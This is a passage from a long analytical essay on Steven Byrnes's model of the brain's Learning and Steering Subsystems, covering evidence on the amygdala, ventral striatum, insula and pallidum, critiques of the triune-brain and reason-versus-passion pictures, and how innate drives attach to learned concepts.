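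Cory Root and his colleagues had already shown in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour* (2014) that innate attraction and aversion to odors both depend on a circuit from the olfactory bulb, where smell signals first enter the brain, to the cortical amygdala, a part of the amygdala that resembles cortex. *The smell of fear* reports that when they inhibited the fibers from the bulb to the cortical amygdala, mice avoided TMT less and froze less. When they used light to activate neurons at the front of the cortical amygdala, mice showed avoidance and freezing similar to what TMT itself produces.

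So part of the amygdala contributes to a mouse's response to foxes before the mouse has learned anything about them. But this part may only relay a signal from another region that evaluates foxes as bad. Blocking the relay would stop the response even if the evaluation happened elsewhere.

In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of these the cortical amygdala resembles. They recorded 345 neurons in 13 mice while presenting two attractive odors, two neutral ones and two aversive ones, 20 times each. About a third of the neurons responded to one of the six odors, and a tenth responded to two. A computer program could identify the odor from the neurons' combined activity, but the activity gave no sign of whether the odor was attractive or aversive. The program was no more likely to confuse two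 aversive odors with each other than to confuse an aversive odor with an attractive one. Iurilli and Datta had reported a similar result in 2017, which the commentary *Labeled as Innate, but Not Innately Labeled* (2017) called unexpected.

Yet when Howe and colleagues activated the neurons directly, those at the front of the region caused avoidance and those at the back caused attraction. The neurons at the front send fibers mainly to the medial amygdala, and this pathway controls innate aversion. The neurons at the back send fibers mainly to the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum, and this pathway controls innate attraction.

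These results are hard to reconcile. Aversive odors did not activate a larger share of neurons at the front than at the back, so location alone doesn't explain how a mouse tells TMT from peanut oil. Presumably some later stage uses the pattern of activity to sort the odors into good and bad. Since the mouse needs no experience of foxes, its genes must largely specify how that stage works. If the stage is in the hypothalamus, the amygdala only relays the odor signal. If it is in the medial amygdala or the nucleus accumbens, Byrnes's difficulty remains but applies to a different supposed learning structure. Another possibility is that the neurons lacked a signal that is present when a mouse is free to run away, since the mice had their heads fixed in place and showed no reliable attraction or avoidance during the recordings.

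Some evidence supports placing the sorting in the hypothalamus. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* locates the core of the response to predators in three closely connected clusters of hypothalamic cells. Inhibiting these clusters weakens an animal's defensive behavior, and activating them artificially produces it. In this account, the medial amygdala delivers information about smells to the hypothalamus. However, that information comes from the vomeronasal organ, a separate part of the nose that detects pheromones, whereas the TMT circuit starts in the main olfactory bulb. The review therefore makes the cable interpretation more plausible without showing that it is right about TMT.

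Byrnes put a 60% chance on concluding, if he looked into it much further, that the medial amygdala belongs in the Steering Subsystem. He also put a 50% chance on there being a direct connection from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus or brainstem. Both could be true. He had one paper reporting such a connection in rats, and by August 2024 he had found a second that reported direct connections to the hypothalamus. He also found a thesis about an odd group of cells in the bulb that seem to receive signals about predators and pheromones, and that connect to an area near the medial septum that he already counted as steering. But a direct route would not fully answer the objection to his placement of the amygdala, because blocking the route through the cortical amygdala is enough to weaken the response to TMT, whatever other routes exist.

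Byrnes's most interesting suggestion is that the medial amygdala could be a learning structure that starts out as a relay. At first it would copy each input to a matching output, and experience would then modify the connections. This would allow innate reactions to smell in a region that also learns. But it doesn't fit easily with his definition of a learning structure as "useless until it learns", because a relay that passes the smell of a fox to the hypothalamus is useful from the start. Byrnes could reply that a relay has no preferences of its own. That is a good answer if the question is where goals come from, but it loosens the definition to "adds nothing of its own until it learns".

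A relay also needs orderly wiring, whereas one of Byrnes's arguments for learning from scratch depends on random wiring. In the cortical amygdala, each type of signal from the olfactory bulb arrives at a restricted location that is similar across mice. Howe and colleagues contrast this with the piriform cortex, a larger smell area where the signals spread widely. There is little reason to apply the argument from random wiring to the cortical amygdala, though it may well hold for the piriform cortex.

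### Hunting

Wenfei Han and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could make mice hunt by activating the central amygdala. According to the review *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, the mice attacked both insects and artificial prey. *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* describes two sets of fibers that produce different parts of this behavior. Both release GABA, as expected of tissue related to the striatum. One set goes to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. Activating these fibers made mice start hunting sooner, move faster and take less time to capture their prey. The other set goes to the reticular formation, lower in the brainstem. Activating those fibers increased chewing and adjusted the neck muscles for feeding.

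The innate program for hunting is probably in the brainstem, although this result seems to place it in the amygdala. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* notes that the stimulation worked only when prey, or something like prey, was present. It infers that the pathway to the periaqueductal gray makes the animal respond more strongly to what it sees, rather than directly releasing a fixed set of movements. *Periaqueductal gray neurons encode the sequential motor program in hunting behavior* attributes the order of the movements to neurons in the periaqueductal gray.

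The experiment would be little evidence against Byrnes's view even if the stimulation had worked in an empty cage. He thinks the genome connects each predictor in the amygdala to a particular circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, so activating the predictor artificially should set off an innate behavior. In his view, the animal has to learn when to activate the predictor. To refute him, experimenters would need to show that the central amygdala responds appropriately to the first cricket a mouse ever meets, and that the mouse's first hunt depends on that response.

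Signals also travel up from the brainstem to the amygdala, as Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats*. Byrnes's model requires upward signals of some kind, because the Steering Subsystem has to send the predictors feedback on whether they were right. But a simple alarm signal would travel in the same direction, so the finding is compatible with his model but gives it little support.

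The hunting and smell experiments together suggest classifying the parts of the amygdala separately. *Olfactory Evaluation in Alzheimer’s Disease Model Mice*, a review of smell in mice, similarly describes the medial amygdala as having a key role in innate fear, while the basolateral part only adjusts innate fear but is essential for learning that an odor goes with something good or bad. According to the review, the central part helps form and consolidate learned aversions to odors. It therefore seems reasonably safe to place the basolateral and central amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, but not the cortical and medial amygdala.

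### The ventral striatum

The nucleus accumbens receives many fibers from dopamine neurons, which is partly why writers often call it the brain's reward center. But these fibers carry a signal that originates elsewhere. If dopamine signals errors in the prediction of reward, a region that receives a lot of it is likely to learn to make predictions.

The anatomy supports this reading. The accumbens develops from the same embryonic structure as the rest of the striatum and has the same characteristic cells, medium spiny neurons. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes infers that the whole striatum may run a similar learning algorithm. He calls this idea "striatal uniformity", a term he says nobody seems to have used before, so readers are unlikely to find a literature that tests it.

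Damage to the ventral striatum gives more direct evidence. *Dopaminergic and Non-Dopaminergic Value Systems in Conditioning and Outcome-Specific Revaluation* (Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock, 2007) collects studies of animals with lesions in different brain regions. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus disrupted tasks that involved food itself, while damage to the ventral striatum disrupted tasks in which an animal had to learn that a cue predicted food. In the paper's computer model, the ventral striatum helps to anticipate a reward and to cancel the dopamine burst that the reward would otherwise cause. It therefore supplies the expected value in the reward prediction error, and the reward itself comes from elsewhere. The survey is only suggestive, because it lists the impairments that experimenters found, not the results of a complete set of tests on every region.

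In another experiment that Mannella and colleagues describe, rats learn to press one lever for one food and a second lever for another, and then eat as much as they want of one of the foods. Healthy rats afterwards prefer the lever for the other food. Rats with damage to the core of the accumbens press both levers about equally, but damage to the surrounding shell does not change the preference. The core thus seems to help an animal use a food's current value when choosing what to do. One would expect this of a structure that works with learned values, but the experiment does not show what the shell does.

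The smell experiments are the best evidence against Byrnes here, since the pathway from the cortical amygdala to the accumbens controls a mouse's unlearned attraction to odors. Byrnes is also unsure about the olfactory tubercle, a part of the ventral striatum that receives direct input from the olfactory bulb. He placed it in the learning subsystem because of its embryonic origin and its similarity to striatum, but he concedes that he knows little about it. The ventral striatum as a whole still looks much more like a learned estimator of value than a source of reward, though it may carry some signals for unlearned attraction.

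### The insula

The insula is easier to place because it is cortex. Anyone who accepts that the cortex learns from scratch needs a reason to exempt the insula, and the fact that it processes signals from the body is not one. An animal has to learn what hunger, nausea and a racing heart usually lead to, much as it has to learn what a growl usually leads to.

In the two-lever experiment, rats with damage to the insula's taste area no longer prefer the lever for the more desirable food when neither lever delivers anything, but they choose normally when the levers deliver food. This suggests that they can still respond to the food's current value when the food is there, but can't recall that value when the food is absent. Further experiments that Mannella and colleagues cite suggest that the basolateral amygdala updates the food's value while the rat eats its fill, and the insula stores the result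 for later. If so, the insula would store the food's value without being the reason the food is valuable.

Some evidence points the other way. Dranias and colleagues list damage to the taste area of the insula among the lesions that disrupt tasks involving food itself. This damage might reduce a rat's liking for food, or it might instead make the taste harder to recognize.

The insula also sends commands to the internal organs through the hypothalamus and brainstem, and can influence heart rate and digestion. These commands don't show that the insula steers, because the motor cortex sends commands to the muscles and nobody considers it the source of a person's goals. Byrnes has speculated, though he isn't sure, that some areas of the cortex learn to issue bodily commands as forecasts. For instance, the anterior cingulate cortex might signal that raising the stress hormone cortisol will be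 appropriate in one second, while the amygdala makes the same forecast for a fifth of a second ahead. If the insula works in a similar way, its commands to the stomach are learned predictions of what the body will need.

### The pallidum and the revision of July 2024

Byrnes originally claimed that the entire telencephalon learns from scratch. This rule had a clear boundary, because embryology already defines the telencephalon. In July 2024 he called the claim "a bit too broad" and kept only two of Swanson's three layers, the cortex and striatum, on the learning side.

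He now thinks that parts of the third layer, the pallidum, are essentially an extension of the brainstem's reticular activating system, which controls wakefulness and arousal. These parts belong to the Steering Subsystem. Other parts could belong to either subsystem. The striatum sends much of its output there, so their placement depends on where one draws the line between a learning algorithm and the circuits that receive its output. That is partly a choice about how to describe the brain, and experiments on the pallidum alone won't settle it.

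The revision counts in Byrnes's favor, because he gave up a tidy claim when the anatomy did not support it. It also shows that embryonic origin is an unreliable guide to which subsystem a region belongs to. The pallidum and the striatum are both part of the telencephalon, yet Byrnes moved part of the pallidum to the Steering Subsystem. The argument for the medial amygdala also relies heavily on embryonic origin. In the January 2026 version of his main post, Byrnes still assigns parts of the amygdala to the cortex and striatum and does not list the medial amygdala as an exception, although he mentions the olfactory bulb as a possible one.

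### Where other writers draw the line

Chen and Macosko's comparison of cell types puts the cortex and striatum on the learning side, which favors Byrnes's placement of the insula and ventral striatum. A similar count for each part of the amygdala would help, because a part with many highly specialized types would look more like the hypothalamus. Howe and colleagues have started with the cortical amygdala, where they found excitatory neurons whose gene activity changes gradually from front to back, along with cell populations specific to each end. Gradual change is typical of cortex, but activating the populations at the two ends produces opposite innate reactions, so the result does not clearly favor either side.

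The Asterisk essay counts the pallidum as contributing to the Steering Subsystem, which matches Byrnes's revised version. The essay explains his theory, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun places the amygdala differently. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an AI design with a fixed "intrinsic cost", which plays the role of innate drives, and a separate critic that learns to predict it. He compares the fixed part to brain structures involved in reward, including the amygdala. His overall scheme has a lot in common with Byrnes's, as the Asterisk essay says, but the two disagree about the amygdala. LeCun is drawing a loose analogy in a paper about AI, so his comparison is weak evidence about anatomy. Fear conditioning is also evidence against his placement, because a fixed module could not learn to fear a tone.

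### What a misplacement would change

If the cortical and medial amygdala do contain unlearned likes and dislikes, Byrnes could move those regions to the Steering Subsystem, as he did with part of the pallidum, and say again that every goal starts there. The Steering Subsystem would still pass the origin test, but the result would mean less. If the boundary moves whenever somebody finds an innate preference on the wrong side, the claim that all goals come from the Steering Subsystem becomes true by definition. Byrnes can avoid this by committing to a list of structures in advance and accepting that an innate preference found elsewhere counts against his claim.

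A structure that mixes innate and learned preferences would be a more serious problem because it would threaten the test of independent change. If the medial amygdala starts as a relay and then learns, the same connections might carry both a mouse's inborn dislike of foxes and what it has since learned about particular smells. It would then be hard to change one without disturbing the other.

Some evidence suggests that mice keep innate reactions separate from what they learn. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior*, Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues (2024) let thirsty mice choose between a water port with an attractive odor and one with an aversive odor. The mice preferred the attractive odor but switched when the experimenters made water less likely at that port. The switch depended on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes. The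 innate reaction may therefore remain unchanged in the amygdala while the cortex learns when to override it.

Mistakes about the ventral striatum or the insula would be more serious for the model. If the ventral striatum made some events rewarding in themselves, one structure would contain both a reward function and a value function, and the comparison with MuZero's separate parts would be much weaker. If the insula made some tastes rewarding without any signal from the brainstem or hypothalamus, a goal would originate in the cortex. Byrnes could hardly move the insula to the Steering Subsystem without giving up his claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch.

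The table gives the placement that best fits the evidence for each structure.

| Structure | Placement | Strongest evidence against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Learning | It adjusts innate fear as well as supporting learned fear | High |
| Central amygdala | Learning | Activating it makes mice hunt | Fairly high |
| Cortical amygdala | Learning by ancestry, but unsettled | Blocking its input from the olfactory bulb weakens innate reactions to odors | Low |
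| Medial amygdala | Unsettled; Byrnes gave 60% odds that he would move it to Steering | For Learning, its key role in innate fear; for Steering, its resemblance to striatum | Low |
| Ventral striatum | Learning | A pathway into the accumbens controls innate attraction to odors | Fairly high, but lower for the olfactory tubercle |
| Insula | Learning | Damage to its taste area disrupts some tasks involving food itself | High |
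| Pallidum | Partly Steering | The boundary depends on where one decides that a learning algorithm ends | Moderate |

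## Why the split is not old brain against new brain, or passion against reason

Byrnes's model has a single source of motivation, the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is easy to misread for anyone who grew up with either of two older pictures of the mind. In one, a primitive brain full of urges lies beneath a modern brain that thinks, and in the other, reason struggles to control desire. In both, a person has two sources of goals, a low one and a high one. If either picture were right, the Steering Subsystem would fail the origin test, because the higher goals would start somewhere else.

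### The triune brain

The neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s that the human brain has three layers that evolution added one on top of another. In his model, the lowest layer was a reptilian brain that handled instinct. It consisted of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. Above it was a limbic system for emotion, which included the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus. The neocortex, the six-layered sheet that forms most of the human cortex, came last and made reasoning possible. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the theory in his 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden*. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* partly attributes the common belief in a "lizard brain" to Sagan, and describes the picture as a crocodile, a mouse and a human being fighting over one body.

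The evolutionary story behind this picture is wrong. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) explains that neurobiologists long ago rejected the idea that evolution added new brain structures over old ones, although psychology textbooks still repeat it. Byrnes cites *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) for the point that the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers. One of these was the pallium, which in mammals became the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 560 million years ago, also have a pallium, and their basal ganglia are organized much like those of mammals.

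In a doctoral thesis on the vertebrate brain, Hervas Sotomayor finds clear signs that pallial neurons in different jawed vertebrates are related at a broad scale, but questions whether their cell types match one to one. A fish's pallium is therefore not just a small neocortex. But the broad relationship is enough to rule out MacLean's theory, which requires mammals to have gained a layer that earlier vertebrates lacked altogether.

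The parts did change in size. By Byrnes's figures, the telencephalon (cortex, striatum and pallidum) makes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Those parrots nearly match chimpanzees even though parrots have no six-layered neocortex. The telencephalon only roughly matches the Learning Subsystem, because it excludes the cerebellum and includes parts of the pallidum that Byrnes now assigns to steering. The figures still fit his view that flexible behavior requires a lot of learning tissue, and that several lines of animals gained that tissue by enlarging structures they already had.

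### How old the two subsystems are

Byrnes thinks that in the earliest vertebrates, simpler versions of the hypothalamus and brainstem trained a simple learning system. Evidence from fruit flies suggests that this arrangement could be older still. A fly's smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns what particular odors lead to, and to the lateral horn, which produces innate responses. The fly fits Byrnes's scheme better than the mouse does, because a mouse's unlearned fear of foxes depends partly on the cortical amygdala.

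Flies and mammals last shared an ancestor about 700 million years ago. Byrnes suspects that the mushroom body and the cortex both descend from a structure in that ancestor. He also found a 2010 report of separate pathways for learned and innate responses to smell in the roundworm *C. elegans*, though he doesn't know whether the learning pathway learns from scratch. Shared descent would make both kinds of circuit extremely old. But insects and vertebrates might have evolved this arrangement separately, in which case the fly is weaker evidence about our own ancestors. Either way, an animal can have a learning circuit alongside an innate one without anything like a neocortex.

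Byrnes admits that his division still resembles MacLean's. His Steering Subsystem looks like the reptilian brain, and his Learning Subsystem looks like the other two layers combined. The table compares these two schemes and one from Jeff Hawkins.

| Structure | MacLean | Hawkins | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Neocortex | New brain | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Limbic system | Old brain | Learning |
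| Amygdala | Limbic system | Old brain | Learning |
| Striatum | Reptilian brain | Old brain | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic system | Old brain | Steering |
| Brainstem | Reptilian brain | Old brain | Steering |

Byrnes's model differs from MacLean's triune brain in where it places the striatum and the hypothalamus. MacLean put the striatum in the lowest layer, the reptilian brain, and the hypothalamus in the middle one. Byrnes puts the striatum in the Learning Subsystem and the hypothalamus in the Steering Subsystem. These are two of the most important structures for motivation, so a reader who equates the Steering Subsystem with the reptilian brain will misunderstand how the model explains motivation.

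### Hawkins's old and new brain

Hawkins opens *A Thousand Brains* (2021) with a chapter called "Old Brain—New Brain". He calls the neocortex the new brain and the rest of the brain the old brain.

Once the anatomy is corrected, Hawkins's account of how the old brain and the neocortex interact is close to Byrnes's. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show how to reach a place but has no wish to go there. In his example, the old brain signals hunger and the neocortex identifies two places to find food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases stress hormones and other signals that stop the plan to cross the field.

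Byrnes and Hawkins disagree about where the nobler motives come from. The Kirkus review of *A Thousand Brains* summarizes Hawkins as saying that a "reptilian" brain ensures survival and reproduction, while the neocortex allows people to devote their lives to things like philosophy and poetry. Byrnes could accept this, since writing poetry requires a cortex. But he thinks Hawkins goes further and attributes the desire to understand the universe to the neocortex itself, and hunger and lust to the old brain. That contradicts the comparison of the neocortex to a map. If the neocortex has no goals and "we" are the neocortex, then we can't hope for a better future or plot to overrule our brainstems. Hawkins could reply that the neocortex gets its ambitions from the old brain and then pursues them, but this would concede that all motivation starts in the old brain.

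Hawkins also uses the division between old brain and new brain to argue that intelligent machines will be safe, because they will have no drives unless designers deliberately add them. Byrnes replies that designers will add them. Hawkins himself doesn't want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. A machine's safety would then depend on which drives it has and what they lead it to do. Even if a neocortex is harmless on its own, that is little evidence that a machine with drives would be safe.

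### Plato and Hume

The idea that reason and passion compete is much older than neuroscience. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a charioteer, who represents reason, driving two winged horses. One horse loves honor and obeys spoken commands, while the other is unruly and barely responds to the whip. The charioteer finds the route, but he also longs to see the truth and tries to drive toward it. Reason therefore has its own desire, as well as the authority to overrule the horses.

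David Hume rejected the idea that reason and passion oppose each other in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that we use reason to discover facts, including what causes what. A traveler can use it to work out that one road leads home and another leads to a swamp, but this won't affect his choice if he doesn't care where he ends up. Hume argued that because reason can't produce an impulse by itself, it can't resist one either, and only another passion can. This is why he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

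Hume also tried to explain why people believe otherwise. Some passions, such as kindness to children, are calm enough to influence what people do without causing much inner disturbance, so people mistake them for reason. He thought that people show what we call strength of mind when their calm passions prevail over their violent ones.

Byrnes's model is close to Hume's and far from Plato's. The world model plays the role of Hume's reason, and nothing in it counts as good or bad until an innate drive is involved. Nothing in Byrnes's model corresponds to Plato's charioteer, who represents reason with goals of its own. Byrnes also accepts Hume's separate argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be done. But the Learning and Steering Subsystems do not correspond to reason and passion. The Learning Subsystem includes a value function as well as a world model, and most adult passions,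 such as a passion for chess, need both subsystems because they are about things that only a world model can represent.

Willpower poses a serious problem for Hume. In *How Is Willpower Possible?*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada defines it as a set of mental processes that weaken, block or otherwise regulate a person's own desires. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette more than anything else, but deliberately suppresses the craving. Suppressing it is itself an action, so if people always do what they most want, it is hard to explain why she would do it. Sripada thinks people can resist a desire that is stronger at that moment, and he explains this by dividing the mind, which would bring back something like Plato's charioteer.

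A follower of Hume can deny that anyone ever overcomes their strongest desire at the time they have it. Julia Haas does so in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, using computational models and evidence from neuroscience. On this view, the smoker who resists must have wanted something else more, perhaps to keep a promise. Byrnes similarly says that if someone gives up food for a friendship, the desire for friendship was stronger at that moment.

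This reply is reasonable, but it can easily become circular. If the only measure of a desire's strength is whether the person acts on it, no one could act against their strongest desire, whatever their brain was like. Hume's view yields a testable claim about willpower only if we can measure a desire's strength some other way or predict when people will give in.

### The hunger striker

Byrnes gives the example of a person on hunger strike for freedom. The striker may say that the desire to eat comes from the body, while the desire for freedom comes from reason or their best self. Byrnes thinks both desires ultimately come from innate drives. In that respect, the conflict is like being hungry and sleepy at once and having to choose between a meal and a nap.

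Byrnes argues that the striker's reasons must end in something that seems good in itself, and that an innate drive must be responsible for its seeming good. We can ask why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, we can ask why the striker cares about that, and so on until we reach something the striker values for its own sake.

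The argument shows that we can't keep explaining goals by further goals forever, but it doesn't quite show that the explanations end at something innate. Someone might first value freedom because it brings safety, and later value it for its own sake. The explanation would then end at a learned desire. Byrnes can answer that the desire still has an innate origin, since the person would never have acquired it if they hadn't cared about safety. In that case, the Steering Subsystem would pass the origin test but not the storage test.

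Each of the striker's wishes involves both subsystems. The hypothalamus detects that the body is short of energy, but it has no concept of a bowl of soup. The Learning Subsystem supplies the thought of accepting the soup and predicts what eating it will be like, and the Steering Subsystem reacts favorably. The Learning Subsystem also supplies the thought of holding out until the government gives way, and predicts how this would feel and what the striker's comrades would think. The Steering Subsystem can react favorably to that too, and Byrnes attributes much of this second reaction to social drives.

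The two wishes do differ, because hunger depends on a signal the body is sending now, while the wish for freedom depends much more on what the striker has learned. The Steering Subsystem therefore arguably contributes more directly to the wish for food. But this is a difference in how each wish influences the decision, and it doesn't make the conflict one between the subsystems.

Byrnes also warns against treating either subsystem as an agent. The Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world and has no plans for the future. He says the Learning Subsystem can't think any thought the Steering Subsystem hasn't endorsed. This is too strong even by his own account, since unpleasant thoughts come up and an itch can hold a person's attention against their will. More accurately, the Learning Subsystem normally can't keep pursuing a plan that the Steering Subsystem evaluates as bad.

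He compares the subsystems to two gears in one machine, and offers a test of whether a reader has understood. Suppose a person considers surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem, and goes ahead because the Steering Subsystem reacts favorably to the idea. The plan depended on that reaction, so it would be wrong to describe this as the Learning Subsystem outwitting the Steering Subsystem. A more ordinary case is someone who takes a drug to reduce their appetite because they want to be healthy. One desire has led them to weaken another, and both desires depend on the same two subsystems.

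### Why one wish feels more like one's own

If both wishes have the same kind of origin, Byrnes has to explain why the striker identifies with one and not the other. He also has to explain why the conflict is so uneven. The striker may make public promises or ask friends to take away any food for the sake of freedom, but rarely plans so carefully to satisfy hunger.

*The Active Self* (2024) explains the split by distinguishing between thinking about something and thinking about oneself doing it. A hunger striker may find the thought of soup very appealing but the thought "I am someone who broke the strike for a bowl of soup" painful. Any appealing idea leads a person to look for ways to make it happen. But the most sophisticated plans require people to think about their own minds, for example to predict when they will be tempted. If those thoughts bring up a painful image of themselves, they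 tend to abandon the plan. The wish for freedom doesn't have this problem, because the striker is proud of it. People then notice which goals they plan carefully for and conclude that these are what they really want, while whatever interferes feels like an urge from outside.

Byrnes once thought that people disown their bad desires because doing so is flattering. He now thinks they infer which desires are their own from what they find themselves planning. He admits that the two explanations mostly predict the same things, but he thinks the new one better explains the tired person who says "Screw being my best self" and goes to bed. That person knows the choice is unflattering and still treats it as their own.

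The same account gives Byrnes an answer to the problem of willpower. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024) suggests that using willpower means deliberately keeping the approved thought at the center of attention so that the tempting one can't take over. Byrnes proposes that this sometimes fails because people have an innate drive to avoid sustained voluntary attention, which varies in strength. He thinks the drive exists because concentrating on one thing prevents a person from noticing or thinking of anything else. He doubts that it exists to save energy, since the whole brain runs on about 20 watts. As far as he knows, nobody has looked for the brain signal that this drive would require. Still, the proposal lets the follower of Hume predict that people will give in more often when the drive is stronger, without waiting to see what they choose.

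A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts argued that the effects of drugs support the older picture. Stimulants seem to make it easier to do the noble thing, and alcohol makes it harder, as if noble and base motives came from different places in the brain. Byrnes replied that willpower requires concentration, which stimulants make easier and alcohol makes harder. Both explanations fit these examples, so a better test would use a temptation that requires concentration, such as a difficult video game that somebody has promised to stop playing. If stimulants strengthen noble motives in particular, they should simply make the game easier to resist, but if Byrnes is right, they should also make it more tempting.

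Ordinary life may provide the best evidence against locating "me" in the Learning Subsystem. A hungry person who says "I want dinner" usually doesn't experience hunger as an intrusion. During a hunger strike, the same drive feels like an enemy, though it comes from the same part of the brain. Social motives can also feel foreign, as when somebody hates how much they care about a stranger's opinion. Whether a desire feels like one's own therefore depends on how it fits with the person's other desires, and tells us very little about where in the brain it started.

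Byrnes also points to people who report that, after extensive meditation, they no longer have any sense of making decisions. Some of them still energetically write books or pursue academic tenure, though one might expect them to become passive if the sense of self were the source of higher goals. These self-reports come from unusual people and can't show what is happening in the hypothalamus, but they suggest that ambition can survive without the feeling of a self in charge.

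Byrnes's claim about planning is less secure. Some people with addictions spend days arranging to get a drug, hiding money and preparing lies, and afterwards insist that this wasn't what they really wanted. Byrnes allows for quick, unreflective plans, such as emptying a parent's bag to find a cigarette while trying to quit, but days of deception are harder to describe as unreflective. He could say that the person identified with the desire while making the plan and disowned it later. Researchers could check this by asking people at random moments during the planning whether the desire feels like their own, instead of relying on what they remember. If many said it felt foreign even while they were carefully planning to satisfy it, that would seriously weaken his explanation of ownership, but not the claim that the two desires share an origin. Byrnes has revised his discussion of the hunger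 striker three times since October 2025, so he seems to regard this part of the model as unfinished.

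## How an innate drive becomes attached to a learned idea

Byrnes's account of the hunger striker assumes that the hypothalamus can react to the thought of a bowl of soup, even though it has no concept of soup. If the cortex learns from scratch, the cells that come to represent soup will differ from one person to another. While the brain is growing, chemical signals can guide a nerve fiber to a particular region or type of cell, but not to the cells for soup, because no cells represent soup yet.

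*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) compares this to an engineering problem. Suppose someone wants to make an AI value trees by adding code that counts the trees in its world model. Nobody can write that code before training, because nobody can predict which parts of the network will represent trees. By the same reasoning, the genome can't specify a circuit that switches on whenever a person thinks about death, or about somebody of higher status. Byrnes gave feedback on the essay, so it isn't independent support for him. But it makes the useful point that the problem arises for any concept whose location can't be predicted in advance, even if some of the cortex doesn't learn from scratch.

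If the brain always learns edges in one place, shapes in the next and people in a third, an innate circuit could monitor the third place. The essay objects that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would monitor the wrong place, yet they still care about others. This shows that people can come to care about others without such a circuit, but sighted people might still have one. The essay puts the chance that the genome can pick out several mental events of this kind at about 3%, down from an earlier 8%, though both figures are personal judgments.

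Innate circuits therefore have to rely on signals whose location the genome can predict, such as those from the eyes, the tongue and the inside of the body. A commenter on the essay points out that animals regulated their internal state long before they had complex brains, so evolution could build motivation on existing signals such as hunger.

### Innate senses

An innate circuit doesn't need a concept if it can respond directly to what the eyes or nose detect. Byrnes thinks that innate reactions depend on the brain's duplicate pathways for the senses, which the neuroscientist David Linden has cited as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

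For example, mice have an innate defense against birds of prey. When experimenters show a mouse a dark disc expanding on a screen overhead, it runs for shelter or freezes. *The neural circuits of innate fear* gives reaction times as short as 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for elaborate processing. Cells in the superior colliculus become more active as the threat becomes more conspicuous. They excite cells in the periaqueductal gray through a weak and unreliable connection, so a faint shadow is less likely to trigger an escape than a dark one.

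A mouse doesn't need a concept of a hawk to run or freeze in response to a looming stimulus. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes the midbrain circuit that determines whether a mouse flees and how vigorously. Constantly active inhibitory cells in the periaqueductal gray also help control the escape. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) identifies two groups of cells in the superior colliculus whose separate pathways help explain why mice sometimes run and sometimes freeze.

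Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, tested whether the escape needs the visual cortex. They silenced several higher visual areas in mice that had never seen the disc, and the mice still ran for shelter as often as usual. They then taught other mice that the disc was harmless by blocking the way to the shelter and showing the disc repeatedly at increasing contrast. After this training, the mice rarely ran even when the way was open. Silencing the higher visual areas during training prevented the mice from learning, but silencing them afterwards did not undo what they had learned.

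The memory seems to be in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a cluster of mostly inhibitory cells near the thalamus. When Mederos and colleagues silenced this cluster in trained mice, the mice started running again. When they activated its cells that receive input from the higher visual areas, untrained mice stopped running. So the cortex can train the brain to suppress an innate reaction, but the memory ends up in a structure that Byrnes's criterion would probably assign to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes could treat the memory as one adjustable setting, like the tally of past fights in a mouse's hypothalamus. That view would be harder to defend if mice could learn about many shapes separately and stored all of those memories there.

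The amygdala poses a more direct problem. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (2015) traces a route from the superior colliculus through the thalamus to the lateral amygdala, and reports that damage to the amygdala blocked the full range of defensive responses to the disc. This is hard to reconcile with Mederos and colleagues' claim that the midbrain pathway drives escape independently of the forebrain. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because they silenced the visual cortex and not the amygdala. Perhaps the amygdala only keeps the midbrain circuit ready to respond. But the lateral amygdala belongs to the basolateral group, which otherwise looks like one of the more certain placements in the Learning Subsystem, and that placement is less certain if an unlearned response depends on it.

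An innate reaction also does not have to be present from birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022), 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days, whose eyes had opened only a few days earlier, did not run from the disc. Four of the mice sometimes froze, so they probably detected it. Mice of that age move slowly anyway.

Innate senses work only for things that look, sound, smell, taste or feel much the same in every generation, such as a bird overhead or sugar. They don't work for bakeries, which change too much between generations, or for debt, which has no appearance.

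### Training a predictor

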